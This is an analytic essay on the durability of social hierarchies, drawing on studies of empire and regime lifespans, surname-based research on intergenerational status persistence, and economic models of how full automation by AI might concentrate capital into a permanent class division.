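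The effects of a disaster on a social hierarchy depend on who holds power afterwards. The Black Death weakened serfdom in much of western Europe, but in parts of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords later tied peasants more closely to the land. Reductions in inequality often didn't last, and inequality in much of Europe was rising again by the sixteenth century.

Scheidel's critics point to large reductions in inequality that happened in peacetime. Income inequality fell in most of Latin America in the first decade or so of this century, as wage gaps narrowed and governments expanded cash payments to poor families. Scheidel doubts that this fall will prove large or lasting. Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that wealth in the twentieth-century West became more equal mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, with war and high taxes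 playing a smaller part. Sweden became one of the most equal countries in the world after staying neutral in both world wars. Scheidel replies that the wars around Sweden changed its politics. That may be true, but if wars in neighbouring countries count as the cause, hardly any European country could serve as a counterexample.

Violent shocks seem to have caused most of the fastest levelling on record. This does not show that peaceful levelling cannot go far, and there has been little time to find out, since mass democracy and the welfare state have existed for only about a century. Scheidel's evidence also concerns the gap between rich and poor, which a plague could halve while nobles kept their rank.

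### How long empires and regimes last

Estimating a hazard rate requires many cases, so researchers have assembled lists. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifetimes averaged about 220 years and followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that a constant hazard rate produces. An old empire was therefore as likely to end in the next year as a new one.

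Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their average lifetime was 298 years, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.34% a year. An exponential distribution with that average would have a standard deviation of 298 years and a median of about 207. The observed values were 310 and 210. A statistical test found no significant departure from the exponential distribution, but Ciliberti had estimated the distribution's average from the same data, which makes a good fit easier to obtain.

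With that hazard, about six of the 168 empires should have lasted more than 1,000 years, and five did. Two of the five, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, lasted around 2,000 years. The chance that even one of the 168 would last that long was roughly one in five, so these two may have been unusually durable. But the neighbouring Cholas ruled the Pandyas for about two centuries, so the Pandyas' long life may also come from counting several states as one.

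Ciliberti also measured each empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half and then stayed at that size until they ended. Longer-lived empires shrank over roughly the last fifth of their existence. People at the time would have seen no loss of territory to warn them that a shorter-lived empire was near its end.

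In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues contradict the constant hazard, finding that a premodern state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. The dataset covered 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. In the same article, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says droughts and other catastrophes are "often" just triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database, of 291 societies, showed the same pattern. It also describes the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, who went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time, which is consistent with declining resilience.

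The two results may differ because the studies used different lists of states. Ciliberti's test could also have missed a modest rise in the early years. Neither study found that states become safer with age, so the disagreement matters less for the question of permanence than it might seem. Weak states tend to end early, which lowers the average hazard among the survivors. A flat average therefore suggests that individual states grow somewhat more fragile with age.

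Modern dictatorships end much sooner. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders, and date its end to an event such as a coup, a lost election or a change in those rules. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median was eight for military regimes and for those built around one man. About 13% of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. Even at a constant 2% a year, only 13% of monarchies would remain after a century.

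These figures depend heavily on what counts as an ending. If an autocratic period ends only when democracy arrives, the median length doubles from 14 years to 28. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, count smaller changes as endings and therefore find far more regimes. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime under two shahs, whereas Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Across the country-years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues have 280 autocracies and 207 democratic periods, while Djuve and colleagues have 925 regimes.

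Djuve and colleagues report that modern regimes are typically most fragile in their early years. This looks like the opposite of the finding about premodern states, but it may only reflect weak regimes ending early. The researchers' data, which cover more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, also show that insiders often end regimes. Coups taken together are the most common cause of breakdown, but the largest single category is a transformation guided by the people already in power, such as a monarchy turning itself into a republic.

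### What a ruler's death changes

One reason insiders change course is that the old leader has died. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill calls death a natural brake on how long any set of values or power structure persists. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, Caplan argued in 2008 that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The timing of major changes in both countries fits his claim. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping's market reforms began two years after Mao's. Gorbachev took over in 1985 after three Soviet leaders had died in 28 months.

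*AGI and Lock-in* contrasts this with an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which was unpublished when the essay appeared in 2023. The analysis indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power in other ways before aging would end their rule. In one dataset that Geddes and colleagues use, which excludes natural deaths, dictators last about seven years on average before being removed.

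The two claims are compatible, because an average gain of four years could include a few very large gains. If nine dictators in ten gained nothing from not ageing and the tenth gained forty years, the average gain would be four years. The tenth would be someone like Stalin or Mao, secure enough to die in office, and such rulers matter most to whether a hierarchy can become permanent. Sandberg's estimate is also about how long leaders hold power, while Caplan was writing about what their successors believe. A new leader can reverse an ideology without ending the regime, as when Soviet rule lasted another 35 years after Khrushchev's speech.

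There is also good evidence that many hierarchies can survive any number of deaths. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that Chinese emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, with a half-life of 10 years. Dynasties fell during that time, but the office of emperor always returned. In Geddes and colleagues' data, a dictatorship outlives the fall of its dictator about half the time. Caste has lasted some 70 generations because parents taught children its rules long before the children were old enough to question them. Death is much more likely to end a hierarchy that depends on one person's convictions than one maintained by families or institutions.

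### What the lists leave out

Researchers can measure a state's full lifespan only after it has ended, so studies of premodern states provide little evidence about orders that are still in place. These datasets exclude caste because it isn't a state. Small and short-lived states leave few records, and their absence from the data makes the average lifespan too long. According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, the 324-state dataset excludes 30 entries because their dates were too uncertain or the society might not have been a state. Even a famous state's end date can be ambiguous. A historian could reasonably date the end of the Byzantine Empire to 1204, when Crusaders captured and partitioned Constantinople, or to 1453, when the Ottomans took the city.

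The cases are also far from independent of one another. Djuve and colleagues found that about 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, compared with 1% to 5% a year in the decades before the First World War. The 1848 revolutions spread from one capital to the next, so counting each as a separate test of how long regimes last would greatly overstate the evidence. The five orders in the table are not independent either. Russia, Japan and the Soviet Union were all reacting to Western power, so they may amount to one observation about Western power.

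The most serious difficulty is that a hierarchy can survive the end of a regime. More than half of the autocracies that have broken down since 1946 were followed by another autocracy. In *From Soviet Nomenklatura to Russian Elite* (1996), Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White found that after the Soviet Union ended, about three-quarters of the people around President Yeltsin came from the old Soviet elite, as did about 60% of leading businessmen. Whether particular families keep their place through such upheavals is a separate statistical question.

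A hierarchy can also end while the state survives. The British monarchy outlived British colonial slavery, which was abolished in 1834, and the Romanov dynasty ruled for 56 years after freeing the serfs in 1861. A list of when states ended would miss both changes, in which millions of people stopped being property or bound labour.

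## Statistical studies of family status over generations

Much of the old Soviet elite kept its place under President Yeltsin, but this was only a few years later, and many of them were the same people in new posts. To learn whether families keep their status for longer, researchers have to follow children, grandchildren and more distant descendants. They usually summarise the result as intergenerational persistence, the share of a family's advantage or disadvantage that passes, on average, to the next generation.

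### How researchers measure persistence

The standard method is to collect the incomes of many parents and of their grown-up children, take logarithms, and fit a straight line:

log(child's income) = a + β × log(parent's income) + everything else

The slope β is the persistence, which economists call the intergenerational elasticity. Because the regression uses logarithms, β describes proportional differences in income. If β is 0.4 and one parent earns 10% more than another, the first parent's child will earn about 4% more on average. If β is 0, a parent's income does not help predict the child's, and if β is 1, the whole proportional advantage passes to the child on average.

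Suppose a family has four times the average income, and each generation's income depends only on the previous generation's. Its expected income, as a multiple of the average, is 4 raised to the power β for the children, β² for the grandchildren and β³ for the great-grandchildren.

| Generation | Persistence 0.4 | Persistence 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Children | 1.74 | 2.83 |
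| Grandchildren | 1.25 | 2.18 |
| Great-grandchildren | 1.09 | 1.79 |

At 0.4, the advantage is nearly gone after three generations. At 0.75, the great-grandchildren still have about 1.8 times the average, and the family needs more than nine generations, or about 280 years, to come within 10% of it. Poor families approach the average at the same pace. A family that starts with a quarter of the average reaches 92% of it after three generations at 0.4, but only 56% at 0.75. These figures are averages over many families, and an individual great-grandchild could be bankrupt or richer than the founder.

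Many researchers have tried to determine which column is closer to the truth. This is difficult partly because a single year's income is a poor guide to a person's usual income. A lawyer who took six months off looks poor in that year's records, and errors of this kind push the estimated slope towards zero.

Some researchers instead rank each parent and each child from 1 to 100 within their own generation and measure how closely the two ranks match. Raj Chetty and colleagues did this in *Where Is the Land of Opportunity?* (2014), using American tax records covering more than 40 million children and their parents. On average, children whose parents ranked 10 places higher ranked about 3.4 places higher themselves, so children of parents at the 90th percentile ended up about 27 places above children of parents at the 10th.

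Mobility at the very top can be much lower than the national average. Sweden has high mobility overall, but Björklund, Roine and Waldenström (2012) found an elasticity of around 0.9 among its very richest families. That figure may matter more than the national one for judging whether a ruling group can stay in place.

Tax records that link parents to children rarely go back more than two or three generations. For longer periods, researchers use surnames. If a rare surname is unusually common among the rich in one generation, they can measure how quickly this excess shrinks in later generations without knowing who anyone's parents were. For example, a surname might be four times as common in the top 2% as in the whole population. If status follows a bell curve, the surname should be about 2.9 times as common there in the next generation at a persistence of 0.75, and about 1.8 times as common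 at 0.4.

### Slow decline among English surnames

The economic historian Gregory Clark has used surnames to argue that status persists far more strongly than the usual studies suggest. In *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins (2015) followed 18,869 people with rare surnames whose wealth at death was on record, and found that the wealth of families was still correlated after five generations. A working paper from the same project, *Intergenerational mobility in England, 1858-2012* (2013), estimated the underlying persistence of wealth at 0.70 to 0.75 throughout the period, despite the arrival of mass schooling and the welfare state. Linking individual parents to their children gave a much lower figure.

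Clark explains the gap by treating income, wealth and occupation as imperfect signs of an underlying status that nobody observes directly. If half of the variation in income comes from underlying status and half from luck, and underlying status has a persistence of 0.8 per generation, the correlation between parents' and children's incomes is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. For grandparents and grandchildren it is 0.5 × 0.8², or 0.32. Squaring the parent-child correlation to predict the grandparent-grandchild correlation would give only 0.16.

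An heir who becomes a poet may have a low income and still pass on the family's education and connections. Their children then look as if they have risen from poverty, although in Clark's account the family's underlying status never fell. Averaging over everybody with the same surname cancels out most of these individual variations, so the average should track underlying status.

### Hidden status or group differences

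Critics accept that the surname averages change slowly but doubt that researchers can learn anything about individual families from them. People who share a surname often also share a region, a religion or an ethnic group. If a group faces discrimination for two centuries, the average status of its surnames will stay low throughout, however much families move up and down within the group. Chetty and colleagues made this objection to Clark's choice of distinctive elite and underclass surnames.

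A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. If half of a family's advantage (in logarithms) comes from belonging to a favoured group, with a persistence of 0.95 per generation, and half is particular to the family, with a persistence of 0.3, the children keep 62.5% of the total. After ten generations 30% would remain, nearly all of it due to the group, whereas compounding the 62.5% figure would predict less than 1%. Clark's model also predicts a fast early decline followed by a slow one, so the pattern alone can't settle the dispute.

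Several researchers have re-estimated persistence in ways that might separate the two explanations. Braun and Stuhler (2018) used linked generations of German families and found that underlying status persisted more than parent–child correlations suggested, but at a rate of around 0.6, which varied across samples. Vosters (2018) combined several measures of status for American families. If each measure was a noisy sign of the same thing, combining them should have brought the estimate close to Clark's, but it barely rose.

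The evidence on surname averages is more mixed. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) reports that Chetty and colleagues found a significant upward bias in American tax data for surnames with more than 20,000 holders, and almost none for those with at most 100. Feigenbaum (2018) found no systematic bias in Iowa. So grouping people by surname doesn't necessarily inflate estimates of persistence. The bigger problem is probably selecting surnames already known to belong to an elite or an underclass.

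Clark's later paper, *The inheritance of social status* (2023), compares individual relatives rather than surname averages. It uses a family tree of 422,374 people in England born between 1600 and 2022, and it adjusts house values for region, which addresses part of the objection about groups. For people born between 1910 and 1997, the correlation in house value was 0.34 between siblings, 0.21 between cousins, 0.14 between second cousins and 0.08 between fourth cousins. Across nine sets of status data, the correlation fell to about 79% of its previous value with each further step in the family tree, and the rate was the same in the eighteenth century as in the twentieth.

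Clark also paired people at random from different lineages and found correlations of almost exactly zero, which suggests that the structure of the data does not create correlations by itself. However, this result provides little evidence about group effects, because random pairs would give a correlation of zero even in a society with rigid ethnic castes.

Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, reanalysed Clark's data and, unlike Clark, found that parent–child correlations generally fell over time on several measures of status. In Clark's own figures, the correlation for occupational status fell from 0.60 among men born in 1780–1859 to 0.51 among men born in 1860–1919. The correlation for higher education fell from 0.54 to 0.37 between the same groups.

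Both findings can be true. In Clark's model, the correlation between two relatives is the share of variation that comes from anything families pass on, multiplied by 0.79 for each step between them. If that share falls while the 0.79 stays the same, a child's position depends more on luck and less on the parents. A child born into a poor family then has better prospects, even though whatever the family does pass on fades as slowly as before. Clark's claim that mass schooling did not increase underlying mobility "in any way" therefore depends on whether mobility is measured by the share or by the 0.79.

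Benning and colleagues also found that Clark had counted the same people many times. His 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins, for occupational status in the earlier period, came from only 1,878 individuals. When they used one pair per surname, the correlations between distant cousins became much higher. The higher correlations could mean that status lasts even longer than Clark thought. But Clark argues that persistence must have been stable because distant cousins are no more alike than his line predicts. If they are more alike, persistence may once have been higher.

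The two sides disagree most sharply about causes. Clark notes that his correlations fit a formula that the geneticist Ronald Fisher derived in 1918 for inherited traits. The fit requires a correlation of 0.57 between spouses in the relevant genes, which gives a persistence of (1 + 0.57) / 2, or 0.79. He concedes that this does not prove that genes cause social status. In a comment that PsyPost published about the surname work, he credited "familial culture, social connections, and genetics."

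Benning and colleagues respond that anything parents hand down, including money, would fit the same formula. In Clark's data, kinds of relatives whose fathers had more similar wealth also had more similar occupations, with a correlation of 0.91. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay*, which unlike Clark's study used DNA data, found a correlation of about 0.30 between fathers' and children's occupations in a British birth cohort. Adjusting for the genetic differences it could measure reduced this correlation by 11%. After a correction for measurement limits, common genetic variants could explain up to 38% of the correlation. Social inheritance and other causes, possibly including rare variants, would explain the remaining 62% or more.

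The critics seem right that Clark's figures overstate how persistent an ordinary family's status is. But if the figures are high because they capture barriers between groups, they are more relevant to a ranked society such as a caste system, where people mostly want to know how durable the groups are.

### Florence across six centuries

Barone and Mocetti tried to avoid the problem of hand-picked surnames by using every surname in Florence that appeared in both old and modern records and belonged to more than five living taxpayers. In 1427, the city was short of money after its wars with Milan, and its government surveyed the property of about 10,000 households. Barone and Mocetti used occupation and skill to estimate each household head's earnings. They matched the surnames with the city's 2011 tax records, which gave them about 800 surnames and 52,000 living taxpayers.

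The elasticity of earnings across the whole period was about 0.04. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than people whose surname was at the 10th. For property wealth the difference was 12%. Both differences are small, and a modern Florentine's surname is nearly useless for predicting income. But they are larger than Italy's current persistence rate of around 0.5 per generation would predict. At that rate, the elasticity would fall to 0.04 in fewer than five generations and almost to zero over the roughly nineteen that had passed.

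Nobody knows how many of the 52,000 taxpayers descend from the Florentines who had their surnames in 1427. To test whether the link between the two groups could be due to chance, Barone and Mocetti reassigned the modern surnames at random a million times. Fewer than 1% of these trials produced a link as strong as the observed one. Giving more weight to rare surnames, or to typically Florentine ones, raised the estimates slightly, as one would expect if false matches were diluting a real connection.

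More than half of the 1427 surnames had no match in the 2011 data, and those families may have fared differently from the matched ones. Some died out or moved away, while others had too few living members for the tax office to release their data. If their descendants kept no advantage, the elasticity of earnings would be about 0.016, barely distinguishable from zero. Under the same pessimistic assumption, the elasticity of wealth is smaller, at 0.010, but more precisely estimated, so the evidence that some advantage lasted six centuries is stronger for wealth than for earnings.

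A constant persistence of about 0.85 per generation would produce the Florentine result, but Barone and Mocetti think it more likely that the rate changed. In one of their calculations, it stayed slightly above 0.9 until the nineteenth century and fell to 0.5 during the twentieth. In another, grandparents directly influence status a third as strongly as parents do, so the earlier rate only needs to be a little above 0.6. The result would also fit an underlying status of the kind Clark proposes, with a persistence of 0.8 to 0.9. Two observations six centuries apart are not enough to determine which of these explanations is correct.

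Some separate evidence suggests that the rate did fall. Surnames accounted for much more of the variation in income in fifteenth-century Florence than in the province in 2005, although the sources are very different. A few occupations show traces of dynasties, with modern Florentines slightly more likely to be lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths if people with their surname had done the same work in 1427. For doctors and pharmacists, the link was too weak to be sure of.

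### Chinese families after the revolution

*Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) studied what happened to the old rural elite in China, which, unlike Florence, had a revolution that deliberately reversed its social order. At the start of the Communist Revolution, officials gave every rural household a class label. Those labelled landlords or rich peasants made up roughly the top tenth of the population. Respondents to a modern household survey reported their grandparents' labels, so the researchers could compare three generations.

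Before land reform, the old elite owned six times as much land per household as everyone else. The reform removed this entire advantage, and the Gini coefficient for land within counties, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one owner has everything), fell from 0.5 to under 0.1. The elite's children grew up without the land and had, if anything, less schooling than their neighbours, because the authorities discriminated against them during the Cultural Revolution.

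By 2010 the grandchildren were ahead again, earning 16% more than people from other households and having completed over 11% more years of schooling. They had nearly caught up with the families of the new Communist elite, to which few of them belonged. (*Persistence through Revolutions*, an earlier version of the paper by Alesina, Seror and colleagues, gave 17% for earnings.)

The persistence implied by a 16% lead after two generations depends on how much richer the grandparents were than their neighbours, and the study has figures for land but not for income. If the grandparents had twice their neighbours' income, persistence was about 0.46 per generation. If they had six times as much, it was 0.29. Both values are ordinary for a country that has had no revolution. Alesina and colleagues make a similar comparison using the chance that a grandchild of someone in the top tenth is also in the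 top tenth. This was 14.5% in China, compared with an extrapolated 14.1% in the United States and 11.1% in Canada. With no persistence, it would be 10%.

The skipped generation is harder to explain with the simple model. If each generation's position depended only on its parents' wealth and schooling, the grandchildren should have had no advantage to inherit. Something must have passed through the middle generation without appearing in its wealth or school records, which supports part of Clark's account. Alesina and colleagues found that the grandchildren scored better on reading tests than others with the same schooling, worked longer hours, and were more likely to believe that effort leads to success. These differences were much stronger among people who lived with their parents, and absent among those whose parents had died early. The recovery was also larger in counties with strong kinship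 clans, so relatives and contacts probably also helped.

The Chinese result shows only a partial recovery by the old elite. More than 85% of their grandchildren were outside the top tenth, and the 16% lead is much smaller than the old gap in land. The government had also reopened universities and private business by the time the grandchildren grew up. It is unknown whether the families would have recovered some of their position under another fifty years of Maoist policy.

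### Families, ranks and wages

Persistence below 1 means that families move towards the average over time, whether they start above or below it. A society can have such a rate without becoming more equal. Imagine a country with 100 estates and 10,000 landless labourers, in which the government redistributes the estates by lottery every thirty years. Persistence is zero, because a landowner's child has the same chance of getting an estate as anyone else. Yet there are always 100 landowners and 10,000 labourers, and the gap between them never narrows.

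Families can also keep their ranks while inequality shrinks. If every family's distance from the average, measured in logarithms, halves in each generation and the families stay in the same order, the elasticity is 0.5 and inequality shrinks quickly, but the correlation between parents' and children's ranks is 1. The elasticity measures how much of a family's distance from the average persists, while the rank correlation measures how closely families keep their order. Neither measures the chance that somebody will abolish the ranks.

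In most real societies, the gap between rich and poor lasts because luck, talent and new opportunities create new fortunes as old ones fade. With a persistence of 0.4 and a constant spread of incomes, about 84% of the variation in each generation comes from factors other than parents' income. A hierarchy could be permanent even if the families at the top changed often, and this turnover might make it more secure if ambitious outsiders preferred joining the elite to overthrowing it.

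The rate can also change with policy, so it is risky to project one century's figure onto the next ten. Within the United States, Chetty and colleagues found that a child from the poorest fifth of families had a 12.9% chance of reaching the richest fifth in San Jose and a 4.4% chance in Charlotte. This gap makes it hard to believe that one rate applies to all families, though it doesn't prove that policy caused the difference. In Italy, 78% of the population was illiterate in 1861, and Barone and Mocetti suggest that compulsory schooling and the welfare state later helped to weaken the inheritance of status. Clark's study of England provides the main counterexample, but the fall in parent–child correlations weakens it.

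All of these studies describe societies in which most people lived mainly by their work. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, still named labour as the largest component of income. Work helps poor families rise, and it helped the Chinese elite's grandchildren regain their position, but reading well and working long hours raise income only if somebody will pay for the work. Wealth seems to last longer, with a persistence of 0.84 to 0.86 in Clark's family tree, compared with 0.79 for his other measures. If labour came to earn very little, families might depend far more on inheritance, and the rates measured so far would be a poor guide to how long their positions would last.

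## Economic models of a permanent class division

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that if machines replaced all workers in production, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed capital heavily. Capital here means everything productive except labour, such as a barber's chair or factory equipment.

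The argument starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that because the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until something like a major war resets it. Large American university endowments, for example, earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010 than small ones. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, but that inequality will probably grow in this way in the future.

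### Why accumulation has tended to correct itself

A worker can use only so many tools at once, so when the rich buy more machines, each machine earns less. Workers also become scarcer relative to machines, which raises their wages. If returns fall fast enough, capital owners as a group end up with a smaller share of income, even though they own more.

Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2. Economists often build it into a production function of this form:

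Y = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. If firms pay for each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, then

capital income / labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose capital owners receive 30% of income and workers 70%, a ratio of about 0.43. If capital per worker rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the ratio is multiplied by 100^ρ. It falls to 0.0043 if σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1) and rises to 4.3 if σ is 2 (ρ = 0.5).

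| Elasticity σ | Capital share before | Capital share after a hundredfold rise in capital per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.25 | 30% | 52% |
| 2 | 30% | 81% |

In developed countries, capital's share of income has ranged from about 20% to 40%. It never fell close to 0.4%, because technology improved while capital accumulated. Most inventions have let each worker use more equipment, which has roughly the same effect in the formula as adding workers.

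Most of the evidence puts σ below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*. They note that economists disagree on the value, but Trammell and Patel take the review as robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems. Both averages are below 1, so accumulation corrects itself in either case.

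Piketty's evidence for a higher elasticity came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was low relative to output and its share of income also fell. If σ were below 1, that share should have risen. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that when he excluded housing and accounted for depreciation and price changes, the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions.

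### What full automation would change

All of these estimates come from economies in which machines couldn't operate without people, so they can't show what σ would be if robots could build, run and repair other robots. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a situation in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, even at high wages, but their work wouldn't be necessary. A shortage of workers would then no longer limit what additional machines could produce, σ would be above 1, and the share of income going to capital would rise towards 100%.

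Almost full automation could have the opposite effect. If a few important tasks still required people, those tasks would limit output, and workers' share of income could rise as everything else became cheap. Trammell and Patel accept this, and their prediction depends on machines taking over those last tasks too.

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as ownership. Trammell and Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a bank's report that has since gone offline.) In that case, if every kind of property became equally productive, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75.

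Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go higher because poorer Americans tend to own capital, such as cheap houses, that contributes nothing to making robots or running data centres. About half the wealth of the poorer half of the population is real estate, mostly their own homes. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for these shares at well over 0.9.

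A Gini coefficient of 0.95 has been suggested for income after full automation, as an illustration rather than an estimate. A society would have that value if 5% of its people split all the income equally and the rest had none. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

### How fortunes would pull apart

Inequality would stay at that level if everybody then paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same return and suffered no losses. But small differences in saving or returns compound. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 8% a year. One reinvests three-quarters of its income, so its fortune grows by 6% a year, and the other reinvests half and grows by 4%. After a century, the ratio between them is

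(1.06 / 1.04)^100 ≈ 6.7

After two centuries the ratio is about 45 to 1. The slower-growing fortune still grows fiftyfold in the first century, so its owners could be extremely comfortable while their share of the total shrinks. If the growth rates were closer, at 5% and 4.9%, the ratio would take about 2,000 years to reach 6.7 to 1.

Trammell and Patel conclude that wealth would go to people who start rich, save patiently, balance growth against the risk of ruin, and can bind their heirs to do the same. In the past, heirs who wasted a fortune could work for a living, but under full automation they would have almost no way to recover. In the limiting case where wages are zero, having no capital is an absorbing state. Owners could still lose their capital, but a family without any would earn neither wages nor returns, and could join the owning class only if someone gave it capital. If wages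 stayed high in absolute terms, which Trammell and Patel consider possible, people could save and become owners, but would probably never catch up with those who started ahead.

It is less clear that the rich would keep earning higher returns. Small investors usually cannot buy into private firms, which held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel expected this trend to continue, but noted that AI could reverse it by making firms easier to value. In an interview that Patel published in June 2026, Trammell guessed that investing in the whole economy would get easier for ordinary people. Even if returns became equal, unequal saving would be enough to keep wealth diverging.

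### Whether labour's share would fall to nothing

A rising capital share need not reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) points out that people keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. If savers want a 3% annual return and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, a machine has to earn 33% a year. For capital to grow without limit, the next machine must earn that much no matter how many already exist. The rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for people also makes last year's machines obsolete, which raises the return a new machine must earn.

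In the production function above, when σ is above 1, the return on an extra machine falls as capital accumulates, but never below a positive floor. Capital's share goes to 100% only if that floor is at least as high as the hurdle. If the floor is lower and σ is 2, accumulation stops when capital's share equals the floor divided by the hurdle. With a hurdle of 33%, the share stops at about 76% if the floor is 25%, and at about 61% if the floor is 20%.

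Nobody knows how far returns on capital would fall. Robot factories that could double their own number in a year would earn around 100% a year, well above the required return, until they ran short of land or energy. Albrecht is right that easy substitution of capital for labor isn't enough to establish Trammell and Patel's conclusion, and they did not show that returns would stay high enough.

The difference matters most to people without capital. Suppose output per person rises from 1 to 10 while capital's share goes from 30% to 80%. Wages per person then rise from 0.7 to 2, and capital income per person from 0.3 to 8. Workers earn nearly three times as much as before and can save, even though the gap between them and the owners is much wider.

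People might also keep wanting other people to do some things, however good the machines were. The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, calls such work the relational sector. He includes any job where customers would pay extra for a human to do part of it, such as that of a doctor who delivers a diagnosis after software has done the rest. In the interview with Patel, he described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. The premium for human work shrank when they heard there would be 500 copies.

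Even if machines produced everything else, most spending could still go to human services, the relational sector. Suppose people spend 70 on goods that machines can make and 30 on human services. The quantity of machine-made goods then rises a hundredfold, while the quantity of human services stays the same. If the price of machine-made goods relative to human services falls to a thousandth of its old level, people spend 7 on machine-made goods for every 30 on human services. If it falls only to a fiftieth, they spend 140 for every 30.

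Trammell agreed in the interview that automating whole supply chains has an ambiguous effect on the capital share. But he expects the share to rise, because inventions keep giving people new machine-made things to want. He imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia reasoning that people would soon have all the yurts and yogurt they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People invented other things to buy instead, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

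He also pointed out that the people who save most might be those who never tire of capital, for example because they want to explore space. They would own a growing share of the wealth, so their tastes would increasingly determine what the economy produced. Imas countered that rich industrialists have usually ended up spending on other people and building libraries. The art experiment shows that a preference for human work exists, but it provides very little evidence about how much a society hundreds of times richer would spend on such work. Imas himself stressed that economists lack the data to estimate this.

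### The "permanent underclass" debate

In 2025 and 2026, people working in AI, especially around San Francisco, began to talk about a "permanent underclass" of people who fail to acquire capital before their labour loses its value. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht writes that this fear assumes AI progress will continue or accelerate, a few American developers will capture most of the gains, and AI will come to dominate economic and strategic affairs. Leicht thinks Americans have some protection even if all this happens, because they can vote for a government that taxes AI companies, and because economists do not agree that automation will leave most people without work.

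In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report a survey of expectations for the American economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts on AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with standard medium-run forecasts of 2.0%. They also expected slightly fewer people to be working or looking for work, a decline about as large as population ageing alone would cause.

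Respondents also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at many cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave it a 14% chance. They thought it could greatly increase growth and wealth inequality and push many people out of the labour force. So most of them do not expect anything like an underclass soon, but they do not dismiss the possibility. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) notes that the survey covers the next 5 and 25 years, which is too short a period to show whether a class division would be permanent.

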